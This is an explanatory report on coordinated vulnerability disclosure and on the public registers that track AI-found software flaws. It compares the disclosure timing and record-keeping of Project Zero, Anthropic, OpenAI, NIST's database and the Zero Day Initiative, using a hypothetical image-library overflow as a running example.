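# Public registers of software vulnerabilities found by AI: what they record and whether openness reduces risk

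## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and made public

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a device. Public registers, meaning any public lists that track vulnerabilities, have existed for decades. The best known is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each entry, called a CVE record, gives one public vulnerability an identifier, so that a software company and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. AI systems now find vulnerabilities in large numbers, and some of the organisations that run these systems keep their own registers, including Google and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Some entries in these registers concern flaws that nobody has fixed yet. People disagree about whether such openness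 protects or endangers the public.

The dispute is largely about timing. Most organisations that look for flaws in other people's software practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a vulnerability privately and publish the details later, under agreed or announced rules. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes happen in a different order.

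### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In a hypothetical example, a few volunteers look after a small open-source library for decoding pictures, a package of code that anyone may read and build into their own products. The volunteers are its maintainers, the people responsible for the software; a company in that role is called a vendor. Every picture file begins with a width and a height. The library multiplies the two to work out how much memory to set aside, at one byte per pixel, and stores the result in a 32-bit number, whose maximum is 4,294,967,295. A file with a stated size of 65,536 by 65,537 needs slightly more than that, so the count restarts from zero and ends at 65,536. The library therefore sets aside only 65,536 bytes, then tries to write more than four billion into them. The excess overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who has prepared the file carefully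 can use this to run their own program. A phone maker has built the library into its messaging app, which uses it to show a preview of each picture as it arrives.

An AI system reads the library's code and flags the multiplication. This produces a finding, meaning one suspected or confirmed vulnerability, which is only a candidate until someone checks it. The organisation that runs the AI holds the only known copy, and perhaps no person there has read it yet. Everyone who owns one of the phones has been open to attack since the faulty line shipped. Their only protection is that attackers may not have noticed the line. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, would end that protection without the defenders knowing.

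The next step is triage, which means reproducing the candidate flaw, deciding whether it is real and rating how serious it is. A researcher builds the malformed picture, feeds it to the library, watches the program crash and works out whether an attacker could use the crash to take control of the phone. A handful of people now know about the flaw, but the phone owners are as exposed as before.

The rating is often a score from 0 to 10 in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. The base score depends on the characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much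 damage can follow. If the attacker gains full control of the app, the picture flaw scores 9.8 (critical) under version 3.1 when the phone decodes the file unprompted, and 8.8 (high) when the owner has to open it first. The same line of code can therefore get two different ratings, depending on a product that the library's maintainers may never have seen. The score also leaves out how likely an attack is, and *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

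Once the flaw is confirmed, the researcher writes to the maintainers. This is day 0. The finding is now *reported*, meaning the maintainers have been told privately, but not yet *published*, meaning made public. The word "disclosed" can refer to either stage, and Anthropic uses it on its dashboard for flaws that may be known only to the maintainer. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also includes the options of telling nobody and of full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. Full disclosure lets users demand action and lets other researchers confirm the flaw, but it also gives attackers the same information while no fix exists.

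On day 0, the finder and the maintainers know about the flaw, and every phone owner is still open to attack. The maintainers do their own triage because they must confirm that the report is right and decide what other work to postpone. The flaw is still secret, but CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party who knows and each week that passes.

The secrecy ends after a disclosure window, which is the time between the private report and the planned publication of details. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities, sets this window at 90 days, though Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced shorter windows from February 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for a similar cut from 90 days. Deadlines were introduced because of experience. Project Zero (2019) recalls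 that its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

In this case the maintainers act quickly. On day 30 they release a version of the library that checks the multiplication, along with an advisory, which is a public notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and usually the fix. An advisory issued through GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, is called a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA). The flaw may also get a CVE record.

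From day 30, anyone who looks can learn about the flaw, while the owners' phones still run the old code. The library is open source, so anyone can compare the old code with the new. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publication, even when the maintainers have not marked the change as a security fix. AI has made the comparison much faster. Silvanovich now treats the delay between a patch and an attack based on it as zero, calling that a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of how attackers behave.

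The phone maker may have first learned of the flaw from the advisory, because the private report went only to the library's maintainers. It must then build the library's new version into its own software, test it and, in many cases, wait for mobile networks to approve the update. The upstream patch gap is the time between a fix in a component and its inclusion in products built on that component. In this example the gap is 30 days, and the phone maker releases its update on day 60.

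Even then, the update protects a phone only once it is installed. One owner installs it on day 75, 15 days after its release, and those 15 days are the patch gap. Other owners will wait longer, and some have phones that no longer receive updates. Willis, also of Project Zero, said when introducing a policy change in July 2025 that, for a user, a vulnerability is fixed only once the update is on the device.

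On day 90 the window closes and the finder publishes where the fault lies, how to trigger it, and perhaps a sample file that crashes the old version. Only people still running the old version can be attacked, but attacking them now takes less work. Defenders can also use the details to test whether the fix is complete, look for the same mistake in other libraries, and judge how urgently to update.

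Real cases are less orderly. Project Zero (2026) describes a flaw in an audio decoder that Dolby supplies to phone makers. Many Android phones transcribe incoming audio messages before the owner opens them, so an attacker could exploit the flaw just by sending one. The team reported the flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025, and the first fixes went out on 18 September, to Google's ChromeOS laptops. Project Zero published the details on 15 October. Samsung was the first phone maker to patch its phones, on 12 November, and Google's own Pixel phones had no patch until 5 January 2026. For 82 days, anyone could read about a flaw that Pixel owners could not fix. Samsung had rated the flaw critical and Android only moderate, which may help to explain why Samsung patched first, although Project Zero also criticises Dolby's advisory for understating the danger. A fix existed in September, so most of the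 later delay was upstream patch gap, the time between a supplier fixing a flaw and device makers passing the fix on to users.

### Why AI strains the process

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took skill and weeks of work, which kept the number of reports down. That limit no longer holds. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe reporters special attention, because maintainers can run the same AI and get the same list of flaws. The judgement needed to tell which items on the list are real is scarce.

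Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026. *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, about 13% of the candidates, and it names human triage and review as the step that limits the pace. Many candidates will turn out to be harmless, mistaken or already known, but someone has to check them to find out which. The number of reports overstates how much checking took place before they were sent. Anthropic sent more than half of them straight to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings, so the maintainers have to do that checking themselves.

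Assessing vulnerability reports is slow work for developers. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer, because a polished and technically correct report can still be wrong about whether a bug matters for security. The reports rarely contain fixes, but curl's developers can usually repair a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it.

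That may not hold everywhere. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of its search for flaws in widely used software, reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The stage with the worst delay probably varies between projects, depending on the size of the team and the age of the code. Finders can do some of the maintainers' work. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This spares maintainers a lot of sifting, though they still have to write, test and release the fixes.

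A queue of this kind increases risk as well as workload, because someone else's AI may find a flaw while it waits, out of public view, for triage or a fix.

### What a public register adds

In the invented case, an outsider would have seen nothing before day 30. The advisory would then have described the flaw, but it need not have given the date of the private report or said how long the maintainers took to answer. It could not have shown when the phone maker would adopt the fix. Had the maintainers never replied, the flaw might have left no public trace until the window closed. Anthropic notes that maintainers have at times shipped a fix without publishing an advisory.

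A register can fill these gaps by giving each finding a dated entry that the keeper updates as the finding's status changes. A phone maker that saw an early entry for the picture library could schedule time for an update before the fix arrived. Researchers could measure how long fixes take to reach users, and the public could compare what an AI company claims to have found with what it later shows. But attackers can read the register too, and if an entry names a library with an unfixed flaw, they know where to point their own AI. Whether a register does more good than harm therefore depends largely on how early it publishes an entry and how much detail the entry contains at that point.

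One view is that publication should begin with a finished advisory, on day 30 in the example, because a warning that users cannot act on mainly helps attackers. Project Zero has tried an earlier start, which Willis described in 2025. Within about a week of the private report, the finder names the affected product and the date of the deadline but withholds the technical details. Anthropic takes a third approach in the register it calls its ledger, publishing a hash commitment for each finding, even before the maintainer hears of it. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a text that is kept secret at first (the preimage). When the text is published, anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

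## The case for publishing only finished advisories

Attackers read public registers too, and an entry that shows only roughly where a flaw is can help them find it. The same entry doesn't help the owner of a vulnerable phone unless it gives them something to do, such as installing an update or switching off a feature. People who favour finished advisories conclude that the public record of a flaw should begin when users can act on it, and that the maintainer should decide when that is.

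Maintainers get this say because they usually know the software best. They know which versions people still run, when the next release can go out, and whether the design already allows for behaviour the finder takes for a flaw. AI reports often get the last point wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits published a comment from one maintainer who found such reports typically right about the bug "but almost always wrong about the security model of our project." The firm chose that comment to advertise its own reports, but Stenberg has had similar trouble at curl. An entry published before the maintainer has checked it may get the severity wrong or describe something that isn't a vulnerability. The maintainer then has to correct the record while repairing the code.

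### Who writes the established databases, and when

The established databases mostly follow this approach. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue CVE numbers. Many are vendors that write the records for their own products. The CVE Program requires each record to include a number, the affected products and versions, and public references, so a record can hardly appear before some other public document about the flaw. However, the Program does not require a fix, so a CNA may publish a record for a flaw that nobody has repaired.

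On GitHub, a project's maintainers draft the advisory privately, work on the fix with the person who reported the flaw, and publish the advisory when they are ready. They can also ask GitHub for a CVE number. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by August, which one of its staff believed was the most any CVE Numbering Authority had published in a year.

The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which several databases share, including GitHub's, shows most clearly why an entry is more useful once a fix exists. Suppose the faulty line in the picture library arrived with version 2.0 and the maintainers removed it in version 2.5. The OSV entry records both numbers, so a scanning tool that finds version 2.3 in the phone maker's messaging app can recommend that the developers move to 2.5. If somebody published the entry before the fix, the second number would be missing, and the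 tool would alert every company that uses the library without offering a remedy.

Two US government databases build on the CVE list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add information such as severity scores and affected versions, a step that NIST calls enrichment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and there is a clear action for users to take.

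| Database | Who writes an entry | Main fields | When the entry appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | A CNA, often the vendor | Number, affected products and versions, public references; severity, type of flaw and credits are optional | When the CNA fills in and publishes the record |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST analysts, adding to the CVE record | The CVE fields, plus a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products | About an hour after the CVE record; the additions come later, or not at all |
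| GitHub advisories | The project's maintainers | Package, affected and patched versions, severity, description, credits | When the maintainers publish their draft |
| OSV format | Each database that uses the format | Package, versions that introduced and fixed the flaw, other identifiers, credits | When that database publishes |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | CISA | CVE number, product, date added, required action, due date | After evidence of attacks |

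None of these databases has a public field for the date the maintainer received the report. Before publication, the public can see at most a reserved CVE number. OpenAI, which issues numbers for flaws in its own products, often reserves one after confirming a problem and starting work on it. The company gives the number to the person who reported the flaw, so that everyone working on it can use the same label. Anyone else who looks up the number learns only that it is reserved, not the product, the type of flaw or the severity.

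A reserved number does not help attackers exploit a flaw or help the phone's owner guard against it, and researchers can learn little from it. CNAs may reserve numbers in batches and never use some of them, so counting reserved numbers does not reveal how many flaws are hidden. A published record can include the reservation date, but batch reservation also makes that date a poor guide to when the maintainer first heard of the problem.

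### A backlog of finished entries

The National Vulnerability Database cannot keep up even with flaws that others have finished describing. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) dates the problem to February 2024, when the analysts' contract lapsed. By that June, about 13,000 entries were waiting. NIST promised to clear them by the end of September, which required processing about 6,200 a month, but it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog exceeded 27,000.

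In April 2026 NIST announced that it would enrich only the most critical vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). It also stopped enriching entries from before March (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A smaller backlog after these changes would therefore not mean that the analysts had caught up. In August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database, with a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

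The number of CVE records has exceeded forecasts. In May, the inspector general's office projected that the total for 2026 would pass 60,000. By mid-September it was above 67,000, and a forecast put the full-year total at 96,000, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*. On 18 November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had passed 100,000. If the last two counts used the same method, the monthly rate about doubled in the autumn. O'Flaherty attributes the rise in records to AI-assisted research. CISA has since proposed a new framework for the CVE programme that covers both governance and the content of records.

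The backlog supports the case for waiting. If NIST does not add a severity score and a list of affected versions, whoever writes the advisory has to supply them, and someone who publishes early may not have them yet. Early entries would also add to the load of people who already have too much to read. One entry for each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates would increase the year's total by more than a third.

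Some evidence also supports having maintainers do the rating. When members of the inspector general's staff independently scored the same vulnerabilities, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST objected that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score, so the test probably exaggerates the problem. But NIST's analysts see only public information, while a vendor can also use its private knowledge of the product.

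The backlog also means that users may not be able to act once an advisory is out. Many organisations rely on software that reads the enriched entries, and they may not notice an advisory NIST has not processed. The inspector general's office examined 226 flaws that CISA had listed as exploited and NIST had not yet analysed. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them, and federal civilian agencies have only two weeks to deal with a flaw on CISA's list.

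### Which flaws did AI find?

These databases show only partly how many published flaws AI has found. The closest they have to a suitable field is the one for credits. Syed (2026), writing to a security mailing list, notes that the CVE and OSV formats both have such a field, with a role for each name, and that GitHub displays credits on its advisory pages once the finder has accepted them. Credits often get lost on the way to other databases. For example, the GitHub advisory behind CVE-2023-22460 credits an analyst, but the CVE record and the OSV file list no credits. The National Vulnerability Database drops credits altogether, according to Syed.

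Where credits survive, advisory writers word them however they like. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has 38 different credits that contain the word "OpenAI". The most common, on 59 advisories, is "OpenAI Codex Security (kylebot)", which names a product. Four advisories credit a preview of the model GPT-5.5-Cyber and state its reasoning level. Another 28 credit an OpenAI employee by name, so it is unclear whether a model, a person or both did the work. Counting AI discoveries from these credits will probably give too low a number.

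### OpenAI's policy

Among AI companies, OpenAI has come closest to making this view its rule. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. The version dated 22 September 2025 was still on the company's website in July 2026. A security engineer reviews each report on an AI-found flaw before OpenAI sends it. The company then writes to the maintainer privately, avoids public bug trackers by default, and usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent.

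The policy sets no fixed disclosure window. OpenAI does list circumstances in which it may publish without consent:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw;
- notifying the maintainer may be futile, for instance because nobody answers;
- the maintainer is unlikely to act, or has not acted with proper diligence;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other parties or the public interest;
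- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also publish when timelines shift or when it disagrees with the maintainer about severity or patching. Even without publishing, it may pass information to CISA or national incident response teams against the maintainer's wishes. These exceptions are broad enough to cover most cases of neglect, but all except the legal one depend on OpenAI's judgement, and none takes effect after a set time. If the maintainers of the picture library kept promising a fix, Project Zero would publish on day 90, whereas OpenAI could wait a year without breaking its policy.

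OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left disclosure timelines open on purpose, as a "developer-friendly" choice. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, and thought maintainers might need longer to deal with them properly. That concern is reasonable for volunteers who already have many reports to handle. However, Project Zero and Anthropic also have large numbers of AI findings to report, and both currently set a default disclosure window of 90 days.

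A harder problem for OpenAI's approach is that some companies need to prepare before an advisory comes out. In the example, the phone maker lost 30 days because it first heard of the flaw from the library's public notice. OpenAI's answer is to warn such companies privately. In October 2026, after helping to coordinate the repair of two flaws in the programming language PHP, it proposed a five-stage plan for critical vulnerabilities, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

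1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and they use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A distributor can adapt the fix to older releases, for instance, and a security company can write rules that block attacks.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans for the fix are settled, the maintainers inform more distributors and operators.
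5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

The maintainers make the final decision about who is told early. OpenAI suggests that they consider how far an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the information secret. Each participant gets only the information its job requires because, as OpenAI puts it, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

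With such a plan, the phone maker could have started work before day 30 without any public notice. But someone has to know that the phone maker uses the library, and small companies will probably be the easiest to overlook. CERT/CC also warns that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and operators how long windows should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

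### What Patch the Planet makes public

OpenAI's main public record of flaws in other people's software comes from Patch the Planet, a programme it launched with Trail of Bits in June 2026. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects, check each security issue by hand and write patches. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), maintainers decide which patches to adopt and how disclosure proceeds.

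The first record, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), counted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues (public bug reports) from a week's work. The firm warned that these figures understated the work. It also listed the items by project, and 32 of the issues were still open at the time. Some of the public items were improvements or ordinary bugs, so an open issue was not necessarily an unfixed vulnerability. Still, maintainers who control publication can choose to work in the open, so the public may hear of a vulnerability before it is fixed even when the decision is left to them.

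The programme's website now has a longer list. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 of them, or 23%. Another 207 had fixes awaiting a decision, and 1,376 had no patch yet.

The list is much shorter than these totals. When the total was 2,036, with 466 accepted fixes, Trail of Bits had about 465 rows in its table. The table therefore seems to include a finding only after the project has accepted a fix, and the other 1,570 or so were counted but not listed. Each row gives the project, a severity, a one-line title and, in all but 17 cases, a link to the fix. A typical title is "HTTP/3 QPACK encoder stream reset leaves stale insert buffer pointer", listed as a high-severity problem in the web server nginx. The rows have no CVE numbers and no dates for the report, the fix or the release.

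Even so, an outsider can learn a good deal from them. Nearly half of the rows concern one project, Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic, so the total is a poor measure of how widely the programme's fixes have spread. Some rows hardly describe vulnerabilities, such as one about an Android background service that fails to restart, and Trail of Bits calls the items "potential bugs". It also states that the total of 2,036 includes reports closed during triage. Accepted fixes, proposed fixes and issues without a patch add up to exactly that total, so the closed reports must be counted in those three groups, most likely among the issues without a patch. The number of confirmed flaws awaiting a fix is therefore probably lower than it looks.

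OpenAI does not always wait for a fix before it mentions a product. In its June announcement, it wrote that its researchers had found and reported more than ten exploitable vulnerabilities in Apple's Safari browser, without stating how many Apple had fixed. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that one run of its system had confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and written patches for them. Each vulnerability would let somebody with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. Such announcements give attackers little useful information, since everybody already assumes that browsers and kernels have flaws. But they suggest that the company sees some value in telling the public about findings before every advisory is finished.

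### The reports that never become advisories

The main objection to this view is that a register of finished advisories leaves out the reports that never lead to one. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws, and the maintainers fix 60 of them after 30 days on average and ignore the other 40. The register will have 60 entries. Even if those entries included report dates, readers would see an average of 30 days and conclude that the process works well, without knowing that the maintainers had ignored 40 reports.

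A silent fix causes a different problem. Suppose the picture library's maintainers release version 2.5 with a note about "improved header checks" but no advisory. The phone maker's scanning tool has no entry to match, so it raises no alert, and the developers may put off an update that looks like routine maintenance. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the two versions and find the flaw. The maintainers may have skipped the advisory only because it takes time to write and brings unwelcome attention, but the phone's owner is still worse off without it.

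Supporters reply that a coordinator such as CERT/CC can follow up these cases without telling the public. When a vendor doesn't answer a finder's emails, the coordinator can find the right person there, contact other companies that use the same code and press for an advisory. The provision in OpenAI's policy for sharing reports with CISA and national teams serves this purpose. A coordinator can also see patterns that no single finder can, such as a vendor that ignores everyone who reports to it.

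This is a good answer for an individual flaw if the finder asks and the coordinator has enough staff. It is less convincing as a safeguard for the public, who have to trust that the follow-up is happening. OpenAI's policy does not require the company to publish how many reports it has referred to a coordinator or how long its oldest unanswered report has been waiting. Project Zero's experience before it introduced deadlines suggests that private follow-up may not be enough, since its expert researchers were presumably doing that too.

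The law can make confidential reporting compulsory. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include phones and most commercial software, to report attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform the public cannot read. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

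The Act creates a dated record of exploited flaws, including some that may never get a public advisory, and lets the authorities notice a manufacturer that does nothing. But manufacturers must report a flaw only once they learn of an attack. If a maintainer ignores a private report and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, the duty does not apply, and the finder may be the only outsider who knows about the flaw.

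## The case for naming the affected product as soon as a flaw is reported

If the phone maker in the picture-library example had known on day 7 that a security fix was coming, it could have reserved engineers and testing time, and its own update might have come sooner after the advisory. Google's Project Zero wants to give such companies that warning by naming the product within about a week of privately reporting the flaw.

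Willis introduced the notices to address the upstream patch gap. He also hopes they will lead companies that build on someone else's component to set up better contacts with their suppliers. The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting* gives two examples of who might act on a notice about Windows: PC manufacturers that time their firmware updates to match Microsoft's, and app makers that embed Windows components.

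OpenAI's plan for critical flaws would warn some of these companies privately. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, and it asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily. It has seen private sharing increase the risk of leaks and slow patch releases, and it found the criteria for who gets included inconsistent. A public notice removes the need to choose recipients, since a small company that nobody would have thought to include can read it as easily as Samsung can. But the notice contains much less than a private report, so the phone maker could plan for an update but could not start repairing anything until the library's maintainers released or shared their fix.

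The second purpose is to show which reported flaws are never fixed. A register that lists each flaw as soon as it is reported keeps a dated record of the reports that maintainers ignore, which a register of finished advisories omits.

Project Zero defended naming affected products early before it began doing so. In an FAQ first published in 2019, it argues that announcing a new report about, for example, Android's media server gives an attacker nothing useful, because all complex software has vulnerabilities. A later section tests that claim.

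### The Reporting Transparency page

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the notices on a single web page. It went online on 29 July 2025 as a trial, covering flaws reported since 1 June. Two of its six rows were for Windows, one was for Dolby's audio decoder and three were for a Google product called BigWave. Each row gave a reference number, the recipient of the report, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline. A sixth column showed whether the vendor had asked for a grace period, which allowed up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready.

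The 2026 version, which Project Zero last updated on 3 November, no longer has the grace-period column. It has three tables:

| Table | Flaws it lists | Columns besides reference, recipient and product | Rows on 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Reported, with the deadline still ahead | Date reported, deadline | 44 |
| Closed | Fixed, or closed without a fix | Date reported, date fixed, fix time in days, First Known User Device Protected | 57 |
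| Past the deadline | Still unfixed when the deadline expired | Date reported | 6 |

Every row starts in the open table. It moves to the closed table if the vendor fixes the flaw in time, decides that the software is working as intended, or declines to fix it. If the deadline passes first, the row moves to the third table until the flaw is fixed. The reference number in a closed row links to the technical report, though the link may not work immediately. Until November 2026, Project Zero usually held the report back for 30 days after a fix. It now publishes the report on day 90, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

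One of the BigWave rows, PZ-426567975, shows how this works when a vendor is late. Project Zero reported the flaw on 20 June 2025. When the page opened in July, the row named BigWave and gave a deadline of 19 September, which Google missed. The policy then in force called for the technical report to become public on that date. The page had no table for overdue flaws at launch, but under the present rules the row would also have moved to one. Project Zero now lists the flaw as closed, with the fix and the first protected device both dated 5 January 2026, 199 days after the report. An outsider could have followed the delay from the dates alone, but would have found it harder to work out whom it affected. The Record could say only that BigWave "appears to be an internal Google product", and a notice is of little use to a company that does not recognise the product's name.

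The last column of the closed table, "First Known User Device Protected", comes closest to measuring what the trial was meant to improve. Its date should show how long a finished fix took to reach somebody's phone or computer. However, 46 of the 57 closed rows on the 2026 page have "Unknown" in this column. The other 11 concern Windows, Oracle's VirtualBox, Apple's system libraries and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In all 11, the date is the same as the date of the fix, so they show no gap. The unknown rows include the Linux kernel, the FreeType font library and the PowerVR graphics technology that Imagination supplies to chip makers. An upstream patch gap is most likely in components of these kinds.

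On the 2025 page, only one row has two different dates. Samsung fixed a flaw in its image-decoding software on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it on 28 October. Samsung makes both the software and the phone, so even this was not a delay between two companies. The column for devices also records only the first one to get the fix, so the Dolby row gives the date of the ChromeOS fix, 18 September 2025, and doesn't show how much longer Pixel owners had to wait.

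Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often has to go back and forth with a vendor before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed, especially when the code is not public or does not go directly to users. Under the November policy, whether a flaw is fixed no longer affects when details come out, but Project Zero still plans to track fixes and point out when one is missing.

The page is better at exposing late fixes, including Google's own. Of the six flaws past their deadline on 3 November, five were in Android or Pixel phones. Project Zero had reported the two oldest on 17 March, 231 days earlier. Google's researchers were publicly listing their own employer as the slowest to act, so the page is hard to dismiss as a way to embarrass competitors.

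The page has also become busier. It opened with six rows from two months of work, and the 2026 page has 23 rows for reports sent in October alone. Silvanovich attributes the rise in Project Zero's reports to language models, but the page has no column for how a flaw was found, so readers cannot tell from it which of the 23 came from an AI.

### The Big Sleep tracker

Google keeps a separate register for flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) dates the agent's first discovery of a real-world vulnerability to November 2024. It also describes a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of a coming attack, and Big Sleep used their information to find the flaw before anyone could exploit it.

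Walker pointed readers to a public issue tracker for the agent's "publicly disclosed vulnerabilities". Two weeks later, Willis announced that Big Sleep would join the trial, so its reports would also get a public notice within about a week and have a 90-day deadline.

The first large batch followed on 4 August 2025, when Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced 20 vulnerabilities. Big Sleep found and reproduced each one without human help, and a person then checked them, according to *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025). The affected projects included the video library FFmpeg, the image-editing suite ImageMagick and the Redis database. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* also lists a graphics engine, printer filters, a small JavaScript engine and a tool for transforming XML documents.

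None of the 20 vulnerabilities had a fix yet, so Google withheld the technical details. It did publish a priority rating and an impact rating for each, neither of which appears on Project Zero's page. Every entry had the same priority, P2, but the impact of a successful attack varied from low to high. The Redis entry was a "medium impact" issue, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. An impact rating can help a company that uses Redis decide whether to set aside time for the coming fix. An attacker could use the same rating to decide which affected projects to search first.

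The tracker's current rules are less clear than those of Project Zero's page. The explanation of the November 2026 policy does not mention Big Sleep, so it is unclear whether the agent's reports will follow the shorter deadlines planned for 2027 and 2028. It also gives no total for the agent's findings. The tracker may cover only part of the agent's work, because Walker promised a list of flaws that Google had disclosed publicly, and Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes Big Sleep as helping to protect the company's own systems, including Chrome. Counting the tracker's entries would therefore give a minimum for what the agent has found.

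### The Zero Day Initiative's list

Public notices of unfixed flaws are much older than AI bug-hunting. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. The security company TippingPoint launched it in 2005, and it is now part of Trend Micro. On 28 August 2006, it began publishing a list of flaws that vendors had not yet fixed. Naraine (2006), in *Unpatched Flaws to Be Published*, counted 29, including six in Microsoft software. eEye Digital Security had already kept a similar list for more than a year, according to Network Computing's *TippingPoint Posts List Of Upcoming Bugs* (2006).

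The original list gave the vendor, the report date and a severity level, but not the product. A company that built on Microsoft software could hardly prepare for a fix without knowing which Microsoft product needed it. The list was instead meant to put pressure on slow vendors. David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, told Naraine that the company could act as a "watchdog" when vendors took six months or more, and one report on the first list was already 306 days old. The researchers who sold flaws to TippingPoint had also asked for more openness. In Computerwoche's *Zero Day Initiative marks one year anniversary*, Endler argued that private reporting works well only if the vendor makes a real effort to deal with the flaw.

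Joseph Payne of iDefense, a competitor that also bought vulnerabilities, saw no benefit in the list. He said that it seemed to be driven by marketing and would show hackers where to look. Endler replied that a vendor's name alone would not identify the product. Project Zero cannot give the same answer, because it now publishes the product's name as well. Payne's remark about marketing is also hard to dismiss. The Zero Day Initiative's owner sells security filters that protect customers from the listed flaws before a patch exists, and a long list of unfixed flaws is a good advertisement for those filters.

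Outsiders soon used the list to measure delays. When it had grown to 61 flaws, *The Vulnerability Protection Racket*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, put their average wait for a fix at 122 days so far. None had been fixed yet, so the full wait would have been longer. Nobody could have calculated this average from finished advisories that left out the report date.

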